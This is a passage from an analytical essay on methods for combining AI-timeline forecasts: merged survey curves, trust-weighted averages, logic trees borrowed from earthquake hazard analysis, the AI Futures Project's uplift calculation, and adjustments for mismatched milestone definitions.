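(Adamczewski's table gives 2110 for the FAOL median, but the text quotes 2116, the survey paper's figure.)

The merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, when both of the published curves it seems to combine are still below 80%. A linear pool of the two couldn't do that. With equal weights, it would reach only 65% in 2110, when HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%. Averaging the two curves' quantiles would put the 80% date around 2477.

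This happens because the table mixes two averaging rules, the median and the mean. Suppose five respondents give an event chances of 100%, 95%, 80%, 20% and 0% by a late date. The median is 80%, but the two low answers reduce the mean to 59%. For an early date, the chances might be 60%, 10%, 2%, 0% and 0%. The median is then 2%, but the single answer of 60% raises the mean to 14%. So a median curve tends to start rising later than a mean curve and finish earlier, and Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he plotted.

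The merged curve therefore looks more certain than either of its inputs, rising from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. It is steeper because the median does not depend on how far the most skeptical and most optimistic respondents are from the middle, not because anyone became more confident when the questions were merged.

Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median was an improvement as "very low". He chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one averages probabilities or dates. The linear pool was a reasonable alternative, but averaging dates was unworkable because a few people had entered enormous numbers, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because many respondents' curves were almost at 0% or 100%, and a single such value can determine the result.

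One way to avoid that problem is to cap extreme answers before using the geometric rule. Adamczewski found that capping all answers at about 10% and 90% gave roughly the same result as the linear pool. So in these data, the linear pool depends little on whether a respondent said 10% or 0.1%.

The choice of curve mattered much less. Each respondent gave only three points, and the original analysis fitted a gamma distribution, which usually can't pass through all three. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every point, but the combined results hardly changed.

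#### How much the wording mattered

The survey varied the form of its questions as well as the milestone. Half the respondents received probabilities and supplied years, and the other half received years and supplied probabilities. The median answers were:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
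| FAOL | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

People asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave one 20 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year reached 50% only at 40 years. Forecasts for single jobs differed in the same way. When given the year 2043, the median respondent thought there was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then. Of those asked to name the year with a 50% chance, about 85% said 2043 or earlier.

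Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. When both groups answered in years, the 50% point rose from 20 years to 70.

Adamczewski argues that the HLMI and FAOL forecasts should be merged because they answer two wordings of one question. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The survey's authors wrote that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, or at least to suggest that FAOL is close. By the implication rule, FAOL's median then shouldn't be later than HLMI's, yet it was more than sixty years later. The gap is therefore hard to read as a considered belief about two different events.

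He also argues that the original authors had already pooled answers from people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. Someone who objects to merging answers to differently worded questions should object to that too.

Publishing the survey's HLMI and FAOL results separately mostly led people to quote HLMI, which had the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

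One argument against merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that the questionnaire presented the two questions differently. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the FAOL question did not. The FAOL question also came after several questions about particular occupations. Someone who has just been thinking about a surgeon's job may notice responsibilities that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Respondents may therefore have pictured different events, even if one logically implies the other.

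The comparison with the two answer formats is also weaker than it looks. A year and a probability can describe the same curve for the same event, so pooling them still gives a forecast of that event. Pooling forecasts about tasks with forecasts about occupations combines different events, unless one has already accepted that they are the same.

Adamczewski is probably right that much of the gap comes from wording, but that doesn't make the midpoint a good forecast. He resampled the FAOL answers so that both questions would count equally, although more people had answered about HLMI. Equal weights make sense if the two wordings bias the answers by similar amounts in opposite directions, but the survey doesn't show that they do. The FAOL answers deserve more weight if people carelessly read "every task" as "most tasks", while the HLMI answers deserve more if the list of occupations made people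 too pessimistic.

The merged curve is more useful as a summary of what researchers say when asked about full automation in various ways. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of answers alongside it, and is much more confident about that than about merging. The merged figures look rather less firm next to those ranges. The merged chance is 20% by 2048, but the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. By 2103 the merged chance is 80%, and the middle half gave chances from 25% to 100%.

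The labour ministry doesn't need the merged curve either, because HLMI nearly implies the ministry's target. If the ministry trusted the HLMI answers, it could infer a chance of roughly 80% or more by 2110, with some allowance for the gaps between the definitions. Averaging in FAOL would weaken that lower bound to 65% for no benefit.

### Epoch AI's trust weights

In a 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI combined forecasts that had less in common. Eight staff members weighted each one by how far they trusted it. The review handled explicit models separately from personal and group judgments, and these were the judgments:

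| Forecast | Target | Weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | AI passes a hostile Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | AGI under the site's definition | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI forecaster | Transformative AI, roughly AI that would transform the economy | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI | Transformative AI | 0.12 | 44% |
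| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | HLMI | 0.08 | 40% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | | | **57%** |

Epoch AI warned that the forecasts used different definitions of their targets and that readers should take the combined figures with an "extra pinch of salt". The weights don't correct for this because they measure how likely staff thought each forecaster was to be well calibrated, so an excellent forecast of the wrong event would receive a high weight. To correct for the different definitions, Epoch AI would have had to adjust the forecasts before averaging them.

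Epoch AI used the linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions, and it treated a model's weight as the probability that those assumptions were right. The geometric rule seemed better for judgments, because each forecaster had presumably already considered all the evidence. This distinction is sensible, but under either rule the forecasts being averaged still need to predict the same event. One of the models forecasts when an entire human brain will be simulated, which could happen long after transformative AI arrives. This mismatch distorted the combined forecast only a little, because staff gave that model a weight of just 0.03.

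The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Staff gave Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed for AI partly from the human brain, weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. Applying one person's weights to the models' published figures gives a 16% chance by 2050, and another's gives 41%.

Epoch AI thought the choice of averaging rule mattered even more. One model, based on the number of scientific insights still needed for AI, had a median beyond the year 3000. Its weight was also just 0.03, but if Epoch AI had averaged dates, the model would have made the combined median almost thirty years later than if its median had matched that of biological anchors.

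Curve fitting also affected the published figures. The models' listed chances by 2030 range from 1% to 8%, and their weighted average is 6%, but Epoch AI published 8%. It first fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast, and the fitted curves probably didn't pass exactly through the listed points. The two-percentage-point gap is minor compared with a 44-year difference in medians, but anyone who reuses a combined forecast should check that they can reproduce it from its inputs.

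### Dashboards that average platform questions

Dashboards do the same kind of averaging continuously. Goodheart Labs runs one that combines questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events. On 23 May 2026, the dashboard gave a combined AGI date of 2031 with an 80% interval of 2027–2043, according to *Timeline*, a personal web page that tracks AGI predictions. *Timeline* notes that the dashboard mixes differently worded questions, including some about AGI and markets on a Turing test.

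A machine could pass a Turing test years before it could do most jobs, so some of that interval's sixteen-year width may come from combining forecasts of different events. The rest would come from uncertainty about when each event will happen. The combined interval alone doesn't show how much comes from each source. The distinction matters because more evidence about AI progress could reduce the uncertainty but wouldn't make the definitions more alike.

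Metaculus users' median forecasts are September 2027 for the weak question and November 2030 for the strong one. Averaging them gives April 2029, which by the users' own estimates is a year and a half too late for the weak question and too early for the strong one by the same amount. Someone who cares about robotic skill would do better to use the strong question's forecast directly.

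## Weighing alternative measures in a logic tree

An analyst who has settled on one target may still have several ways to estimate when it will arrive. Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue each give a date for the Automated Coder (AC), and nobody knows which is the best guide. In a logic tree, the analyst treats these measures as alternative assumptions, gives each a weight and its own forecast, and combines the forecasts using those weights. The method comes from earthquake research. According to OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a hazard-calculation program, Kulkarni and others proposed it in 1984, and researchers have argued since 2005 about what the branches and weights mean.

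### Building the tree

Every path through the tree must end in a forecast of the same target, here "an AC exists by January 2030". The analyst branches first on which proxy tracks AC, then on how that proxy will grow, and finally on which level of it corresponds to AC. The weights at each fork must add up to one, and a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

To take some invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives uplift a weight of 0.5, revenue 0.3 and time horizon 0.2. On the time-horizon branch, the analyst thinks it equally likely that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or that the doublings will speed up. It also seems equally likely that AC needs a horizon of one working year or of a hundred. That makes four paths, each with a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05:

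| Trend | Horizon needed for AC | Chance of AC by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings speed up | 1 year | 60% |
| Doublings speed up | 100 years | 20% |
| Steady doubling | 1 year | 40% |
| Steady doubling | 100 years | 0% |

The four average 30%, which becomes the forecast for the time-horizon branch. If the same kind of work gives 80% for uplift and 60% for revenue, the combined forecast is

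F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64.

This is the linear pool again, with weights on assumptions instead of forecasters. Repeating the sum for other dates gives the full curve. OpenQuake can evaluate every path if there are no more than a few tens. For bigger trees, it draws paths at random, choosing each branch with a probability equal to its weight.

The weights are usually the softest numbers in the tree, so it makes sense to vary them:

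| Uplift | Revenue | Time horizon | Chance of AC by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 64% |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 49% |

Moving 0.1 of weight from uplift to time horizon lowers the result by 5 percentage points, because those two branches are 50 points apart. Changes deeper in the tree matter less. If the analyst becomes 80% sure that AC needs a hundred-year horizon, the time-horizon branch drops from 30% to 18%, but the total only drops to 62%. The total stays between 30% and 80% for any set of weights. If all three branches had been near 60%, the weights would hardly have mattered.

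### One event or several

The sum is an application of the law of total probability:

P(E) = P(H₁) × P(E, given H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E, given H₂) + …

A logic tree gives the probability of an event only if E is the same event in every term and exactly one of the rival hypotheses, the H's, is true.

An analyst might instead use milestones as the branches. If AC has an 80% chance of arriving by some date, TED-AI 60% and HLMI 30%, and the analyst weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted sum is again 64%. But that is the chance that a milestone drawn at random with those weights will have arrived, not the chance of any particular event. The milestones also aren't mutually exclusive, since all three could arrive by that date.

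These two kinds of tree differ in what evidence would change their weights. Suppose January 2030 passes without an AC. The probability of that outcome was 20% under the uplift branch, 40% under revenue and 70% under time horizon. Multiplying these by the old weights gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and rescaling them to add up to one gives new weights of 28%, 33% and 39%. Time horizon now has the most weight because an AC by then was least likely under that branch. In the tree of milestones, only finding out what the person asking had in mind would change the weights, since no discovery about AI could show that HLMI was the right branch.

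A tree of milestones is defensible only when the question itself is vague. This sum is right for the contract that leaves "AGI" undefined, and for a betting market whose organisers will choose between several readings of a loosely worded question after the fact.

The defence works only when somebody will eventually pick one reading and only that choice matters. More often, the analyst could ask what the question means. A minister who wants to know when AGI will arrive may not have thought about the definition, but an AC and an HLMI call for different preparations, so three separate answers would be more useful than 64%. Published weights also rarely measure what this defence requires. Epoch AI's trust weights, for example, are unrelated to what a reader means by AGI.

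#### Trees made of events

Different events can share a tree if the tree describes how one affects the chance of another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, use a simplified Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events with the probability of each depending on the ones before it. In the same way, an analyst could use AC to forecast TED-AI. Suppose AC has a 60% chance of arriving by January 2029. If it does, TED-AI has a 70% chance by January 2031, and if it doesn't, 10%. The chance of TED-AI by January 2031 is then

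0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%.

The arithmetic is the same as in a logic tree, but people will see whether AC happens, whereas nobody will ever directly observe whether uplift was the best proxy. The calculation uses two milestones, but the 46% applies only to TED-AI.

McCaslin and colleagues studied which earlier events are most informative about a distant one. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their beliefs. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from existing platforms.

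Snap judgments from eight people are weak evidence for that ratio. The study's scoring method is still useful because it measures how much a milestone matters to a particular question. A popular question about human-machine intelligence parity would have reduced these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only 0.14%, compared with 6.34% for the best new question, which was about AI causing large-scale deaths. Even an accurate forecast of a capability milestone may do little to reduce uncertainty about the outcome someone cares about.

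### What the weights mean

Earthquake researchers estimate how likely it is that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Properly checking their models would take thousands of years of data, but their records cover only a few centuries, so they put competing models on the branches of a logic tree. The accepted rule is that the branches must be mutually exclusive, so that choosing one rules out the others, and collectively exhaustive, so that no possibility is missing. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet this rule, and trace many of the method's pitfalls to it. Exhaustiveness is harder to achieve than exclusivity because it requires knowing about every possible model in advance.

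It is hard to make the branches of an AI tree both mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Uplift and revenue could both be good guides to AC, so "uplift tracks AC" and "revenue tracks AC" aren't mutually exclusive. It's also possible that uplift, revenue and time horizon all fail to track AC. An analyst can add a "none of these" branch with its own wide forecast. With a weight of 0.1 and a 30% chance of AC by January 2030, that branch would lower the earlier result from 64% to 61%.

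Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that the weights are real probabilities. He holds that no model is true but some are better than others, so he treats a weight as the probability that a model is the best of those considered, rather than the probability that it is true. Exactly one of them must be the best, so the weights sum to one.

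This solves the problem with the weights, but the formula now requires the chance of AC by January 2030 *given that uplift is the best of the three methods*, and the analyst has only the uplift method's own output of 80%. The two are equal only if the best method is also a good one, and the best of three bad methods could still be off by years. Assuming that the best method is good is reasonable for a mature science with many tested models, but much more doubtful for three ways of predicting the date of an unprecedented event.

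#### An average or a range

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), object to treating the weighted average as the answer. They imagine two boys with biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is

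¼ × (0.4 + 0.3) + ⅙ × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) = 54%.

If they pick a coin again before every toss, 54% of tosses will come up heads in the long run. But if one boy keeps tossing the same unknown coin, the long-run figure will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. Earthquake hazard is like the second game, since the same branch of the tree should apply every year.

Their alternative, ensemble modelling, treats the branches as a sample from a wider range of reasonable models. The analyst fits a smooth distribution to the branch results and reports the whole distribution. Applying their method to the three invented AC branches, with the same kind of curve, gives an average of 64% and an 80% range from about 37% to 88%. Forecasts with the same average can have very different ranges, and a forecast with a wider range is likely to change more as people learn more.

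Marzocchi and colleagues looked at 7,200 results from one large Californian logic tree. A smooth single-peaked curve fitted the results for Los Angeles very well, but the results for the city of Redding fell into two clusters. To fit a curve to the Redding results, the analyst has to decide whether the gap between the clusters is real or whether the models happened to explore only the extremes. An analyst using an AI tree would face the same decision if one assumption about the time-horizon trend put AC in 2028 and another put it in 2049.

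It is less clear how far the objection to averages applies to AI. An earthquake model can be right or wrong about a long-run frequency, but the first arrival of AC is a single event. Someone betting on a single toss of the unknown coin should still use 54%. The average is therefore the right single number for a decision that depends on whether AC arrives by January 2030, and the range is best read as an indication of how far that average might move.

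#### Judging the result directly

A more radical proposal is to do without precise weights. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that evidence too poor to support a precise forecast is also too poor to support precise weights on the models behind it. Experts often give only qualitative judgments, and turning "fairly plausible" into 0.3 is partly arbitrary. They may also not see how a choice early in the tree affects the final number.

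Zanetti would have the experts look at the final estimates and say how confident they are in them. In the example, eleven models give estimates of the number of magnitude 4.5 earthquakes in Italy each year, ranging from about 3 to about 17, with a weighted average of 5.7. The two models that the expert panel rated highest give 4.75 and 6.1. The panel could be highly confident that the answer is close to one of those two values without believing that it is 5.4, halfway between them, and an average would not show this.

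For AC, a panel might say that it is highly confident the chance by January 2030 is above 30%, moderately confident it is above 50%, and not at all sure about anything more precise. This is probably a more honest description of what most forecasters know, but it is harder to use, because comparing the expected costs of two policies requires a number. Zanetti suggests requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher, so that a high-stakes decision would rely only on the broad statements. The panel still has to agree on what "moderately confident" means, and there is no long record of AC forecasts to check it against.

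### The August 2026 mixture

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update uses the same structure as the invented tree. Its model simulates the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and AC arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. The original model set that level using time horizon alone. Lifland and colleagues added two more methods and ran the model separately with each of the three, and each author then chose weights for combining the results. This is a proper logic tree and not a mixture of definitions, because all three methods set the level required for AC.

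A forecaster who uses time horizon chooses a horizon that seems long enough for AC and a trend for reaching it, while one who uses revenue chooses an income level for the leading AI developer. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but the authors expected that to slow soon and used a current rate of five to seven times a year. At that rate, revenue would take 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold and 28 to 34 months to grow a hundredfold, so the forecast date depends heavily on which revenue the forecaster associates with AC.

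The authors give most weight to uplift because the level that corresponds to AC is clearer for uplift than for the other two measures, and uplift's growth looks closer to a steady exponential than time horizon's does. METR suggested in February that time horizon was too poorly defined for this purpose, and that even rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter intervals. Time horizon is easier to measure, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work at OpenAI and Google. Whether this makes AC forecasts too early depends on the level a forecaster chose, since someone who set a very long benchmark horizon for AC because real work is messier has already allowed for the difference.

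#### The uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also give a simple version of the uplift method that anyone can do by hand. An uplift of 1x means AI isn't helping at all, so they track the growth of uplift *minus one*. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, 20x at AC, and a doubling of uplift minus one every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

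log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings, or 4.25 × 5 = 21 months.

Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4x, as in Anthropic's staff survey | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x, the top of METR's measured range | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| AC needs 32x, the full model's median | 4.95 | September 2028 |
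| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |

The required uplift matters little, because raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling. This is an advantage over time horizon. Today's uplift matters more, but nobody can measure it well.

The doubling time is also shaky. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecast lengthens this to about three and a half months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. But the 1.25x figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the 4x figure is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the increase could come from comparing different groups and kinds of average.

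The authors suspect that employees exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration has been increasing. This is true if employees overstate uplift minus one by a constant factor. But if they overstate uplift itself by a constant 20%, the true figures are 1.04x and 3.33x, so uplift minus one grew 56-fold in seven months and its doubling time was about five weeks. Uplift in the first survey was close to one, so a small error in it greatly changes uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's choice of five months was mostly a judgment, based partly on the views of Lifland and of Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher.

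In the full model, uplift minus one also doubles faster and faster as AC gets closer. The model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but the curve would level off above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its current doubling time, and the model calculates the capability at which AIs could do every coding task.

### How much the agreement is worth

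With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates for AC, which made him slightly more confident. He chose those inputs before working out the results, but Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

When the branches agree like this, the weights hardly affect the forecast, and it is more important to know how likely the branches are to be wrong together. Suppose each method typically misses by 12 months. If their errors are independent, an average of the three typically misses by 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average misses by almost 11 months, so the second and third methods add very little accuracy. Even three independent and unbiased methods would all err in the same direction a quarter of the time.

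The three methods use the same simulation of how compute, staff numbers and AI's own contribution to research will grow, and Halstead noted that some of the simulation's input data hadn't been updated since December 2025. The same people also chose the inputs for every method, including the levels of horizon and revenue that correspond to AC. A forecaster who already expects AC in about 18 months will find it natural to pick a revenue figure that AI companies might reach by then. The forecaster could do this honestly, since there is almost no evidence to contradict the choice.

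Kokotajlo found a fourth source of agreement in *AI 2027*. Its authors estimated that reality was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put AC in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the pace was nearer 60%. But that estimate averages several measures, including uplift and revenue, so it reuses some of the same evidence. The measures also sometimes differ. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that in an earlier grading of the scenario, uplift was only 17% of its predicted level while revenue was 80%, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began.

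Marzocchi and colleagues recommend that weights reflect both how much people trust the models and how strongly the models are correlated. If weights ignore correlation, a near-copy of an existing model gets a full share of the weight. In the invented tree, equal weights gave 57%. Splitting uplift into two almost identical branches, one for surveys and one for expert estimates, and weighting all four branches equally would raise that to 62.5% without any new evidence.

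#### An error on every branch

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model was an early AI forecast of this type. Cotra weighted and combined several estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, based on comparisons with things like the human brain and evolution. These were alternative estimates of the same requirement, so combining them in a logic tree was sound in principle.

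Cotra also had to assume how fast algorithms would improve to turn any of the estimates into a date. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who says Cotra's forecast was close on spending and on the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. The 30% came mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. After five years, 30% annual progress makes a given amount of computing power 3.7 times as effective, and 200% makes it 243 times as effective. Changing the weights on the anchors couldn't have corrected this error, because the assumption affected all of them.

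The August mixture seems to have had a similar problem, as it made the 1.7x speedup that Lifland and colleagues derived in November look very unlikely. They based that figure on METR's estimates that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. All three methods use the same simulation of AI's effect on the pace of research, so their agreement couldn't have revealed that the simulated effect was too slow. The judgments they shared may also have made the forecast too slow. Greenblatt, whose view had helped persuade Kokotajlo to use a longer doubling time for uplift, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is uncertain, and a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising, so the August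 model may have been less wrong than it looks.

For their November forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the authors tried a wider range of methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
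| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

Discarding the simulations that didn't match is a drastic form of the reweighting described earlier, and it leaves very few simulations. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because progress between November and May must have been slower than in most of the simulations that matched only the November figure.

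These methods differ more from each other than August's did, and they still mostly point to 2027. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But most of the methods rely on METR's report about Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's progress in the autumn was a temporary burst, or its staff misjudge how much AI helps them, several of these dates are too early for the same reason.

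## Widening the uncertainty when definitions do not match

Widening a forecast is reasonable when an analyst isn't sure how far apart two milestones are. But if one milestone is clearly harder than the other, widening alone can make the forecast worse.

### Widening is no substitute for shifting

Suppose the forecast for an easier milestone is a normal distribution centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years. The analyst needs a forecast for a harder milestone, which should take about 5 years longer.

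| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier milestone: centre 2035, standard deviation 5 | 16% | 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Widened only: centre 2035, standard deviation 10 | 31% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| Shifted only: centre 2040, standard deviation 5 | 2% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| Shifted and widened: centre 2040, standard deviation 7 | 8% | 24% | 50% | 92% |

Doubling the standard deviation nearly doubles the chance of arrival by 2030, although a harder milestone should be less likely by then. The widened curve breaks the implication rule at every date before 2035. By 2050 it almost matches the last row, so an analyst who checks only the late dates will miss the problem. Shifting the curve without widening it gives 2% by 2030, which is too low because it leaves out the uncertainty in the five-year gap.

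The 7 in the last row comes from the formula for the variance (the standard deviation squared) of a sum:

Var(T_target) = Var(T_source) + Var(gap) + 2Cov(T_source, gap).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if late source dates tend to come with long gaps, and negative if they tend to come with short ones. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 years and is independent of the source date, the total variance is 25 + 25 + 0 = 50, and the standard deviation is 7.1 years. A correlation of 0.5 adds another 25, which raises the standard deviation to 8.7 years and the chance that the target date falls by 2030 to 12%. A correlation of −0.5 subtracts 25, which leaves the target date as uncertain as the source date.

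A positive covariance seems more likely for AI. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project pointed out that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years. The same amount of progress then takes more years, which gives the uncertainty a longer late tail. The covariance would be negative if, as Kokotajlo suggested, a late Automated Coder (AC) led to very fast progress.

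If the gap between the two milestones follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5 years, it has a 16% chance of being negative, which would mean the target comes first. That is acceptable when the definitions only overlap, but not when the target can't come first. An exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation never goes below zero, and using it lowers the chance of reaching the target by 2030 from 8% to 6%.

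Because the formula adds squares, the larger uncertainty dominates. If the source date has a standard deviation of 5 years, a gap with a standard deviation of 1 year raises the total only to 5.1, so the gap's exact size matters little. The gap can dominate instead when new evidence makes the source date much more certain. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises this problem with how forecasters used METR's November report on Anthropic. The report is about automating AI research, so it bears on when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. But people who expect TED-AI to come late usually expect the delay *after* SAR, for example because data from other fields is slow to collect, and METR's evidence doesn't address that delay. If the standard deviation of the SAR date fell from 5 years to 1 but the gap's stayed at 5, the standard deviation of the TED-AI date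 would fall only from 7.1 years to 5.1.

thezvi expects a company with a SAR to use it to build TED-AI quickly, which would make the gap short. An analyst who finds both views credible should include short and long gaps in the simulation.

### Allowing for a wrong mapping

The variance formula assumes that the analyst has roughly the right distribution for the gap. There is also some chance that the whole mapping is mistaken, for instance because no finite time horizon corresponds to AC. As with the "none of these" branch of a logic tree, the analyst can give a weight q to a much broader forecast of the target:

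F(t) = (1 − q) F_mapped(t) + q F_broad(t).

The next table applies a weight of 0.2 to an invented broad curve:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped: centre 2040, standard deviation 7 | 8% | 50% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| Broad | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Mixture | 8% | 46% | 90% | 94% |

The median moves by less than a year, but the 90% date moves from 2049 to 2060. This suits an analyst who thinks the mapping is probably fine but could be badly wrong.

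The broad curve still has to forecast the target event. For a target like the labour ministry's, one candidate is a mixture of three forecasts that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their curves overlap heavily despite very different medians, and Ord thinks a mixture of them is a reasonable choice. The mixture forecasts a single event because all three answered the same question, but the curves are now three years old.

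### How forecasters have adjusted their models

An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final judgment after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have published several:

| Forecaster and date | Change to the model's output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) median from December 2028 to 2030 | Shifts later |
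| Lifland, December 2025 | AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032; 90% date from 2062 to 2085 | Shifts later and stretches the late tail |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | All dates one year later, then more probability on both very early and very late dates | Shifts later and widens |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC one month earlier, with slightly more confidence | Shifts earlier and narrows |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% | Lowers the chance at both dates |

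Halstead simply felt that the model's figures were too confident. His adjustment looks like a pull toward the middle, which moves every probability closer to 50%. But both of his figures started above 50%, so they fit a stretch of the late tail equally well. A mixture with a weight of 0.2 on a broad curve that has 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 would also produce them:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

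The difference matters for early dates, because a pull toward the middle raises any probability below 50%. Lifland and colleagues report Halstead's reasons, which apply more to the late tail. He thought unknown problems should make the median later, and that AI might become good at coding faster than it becomes trustworthy. He also listed reasons for earlier dates, including signs that AI had already matched human experts at choosing experiments on some easily checked tasks.

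Pulling probabilities toward 50% makes sense when a forecaster tends to be overconfident in both directions about the event itself, but it can't correct for a harder target. Halving the logarithm of the odds, a common method, turns the 16% in the first table into 30%, which is almost the same mistake as doubling the standard deviation. Averaging every probability with 50% is worse, because it assigns some probability to the milestone having already arrived.

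Stretching only the late tail is justified when the analyst knows of something that could cause a long delay but couldn't speed up progress. Lifland's worry about training data shortages is close to an example. Unknown errors are a weaker reason, because a model can also leave out things that speed up progress.

Lifland's 2025 adjustment shows how hard it is to guess the direction of an unknown error. According to the AI Futures Project, he allowed for missing factors as well as undiscovered mistakes, and gave some weight to other methods, most of which produced later dates. By December, after the corrections to the model, he thought 2030 had been the better estimate. But he and his co-authors now expect a SAR in 2027. If they are right, even the unadjusted estimate of December 2028 was too late for SC, a less demanding milestone, and his adjustment increased the error.

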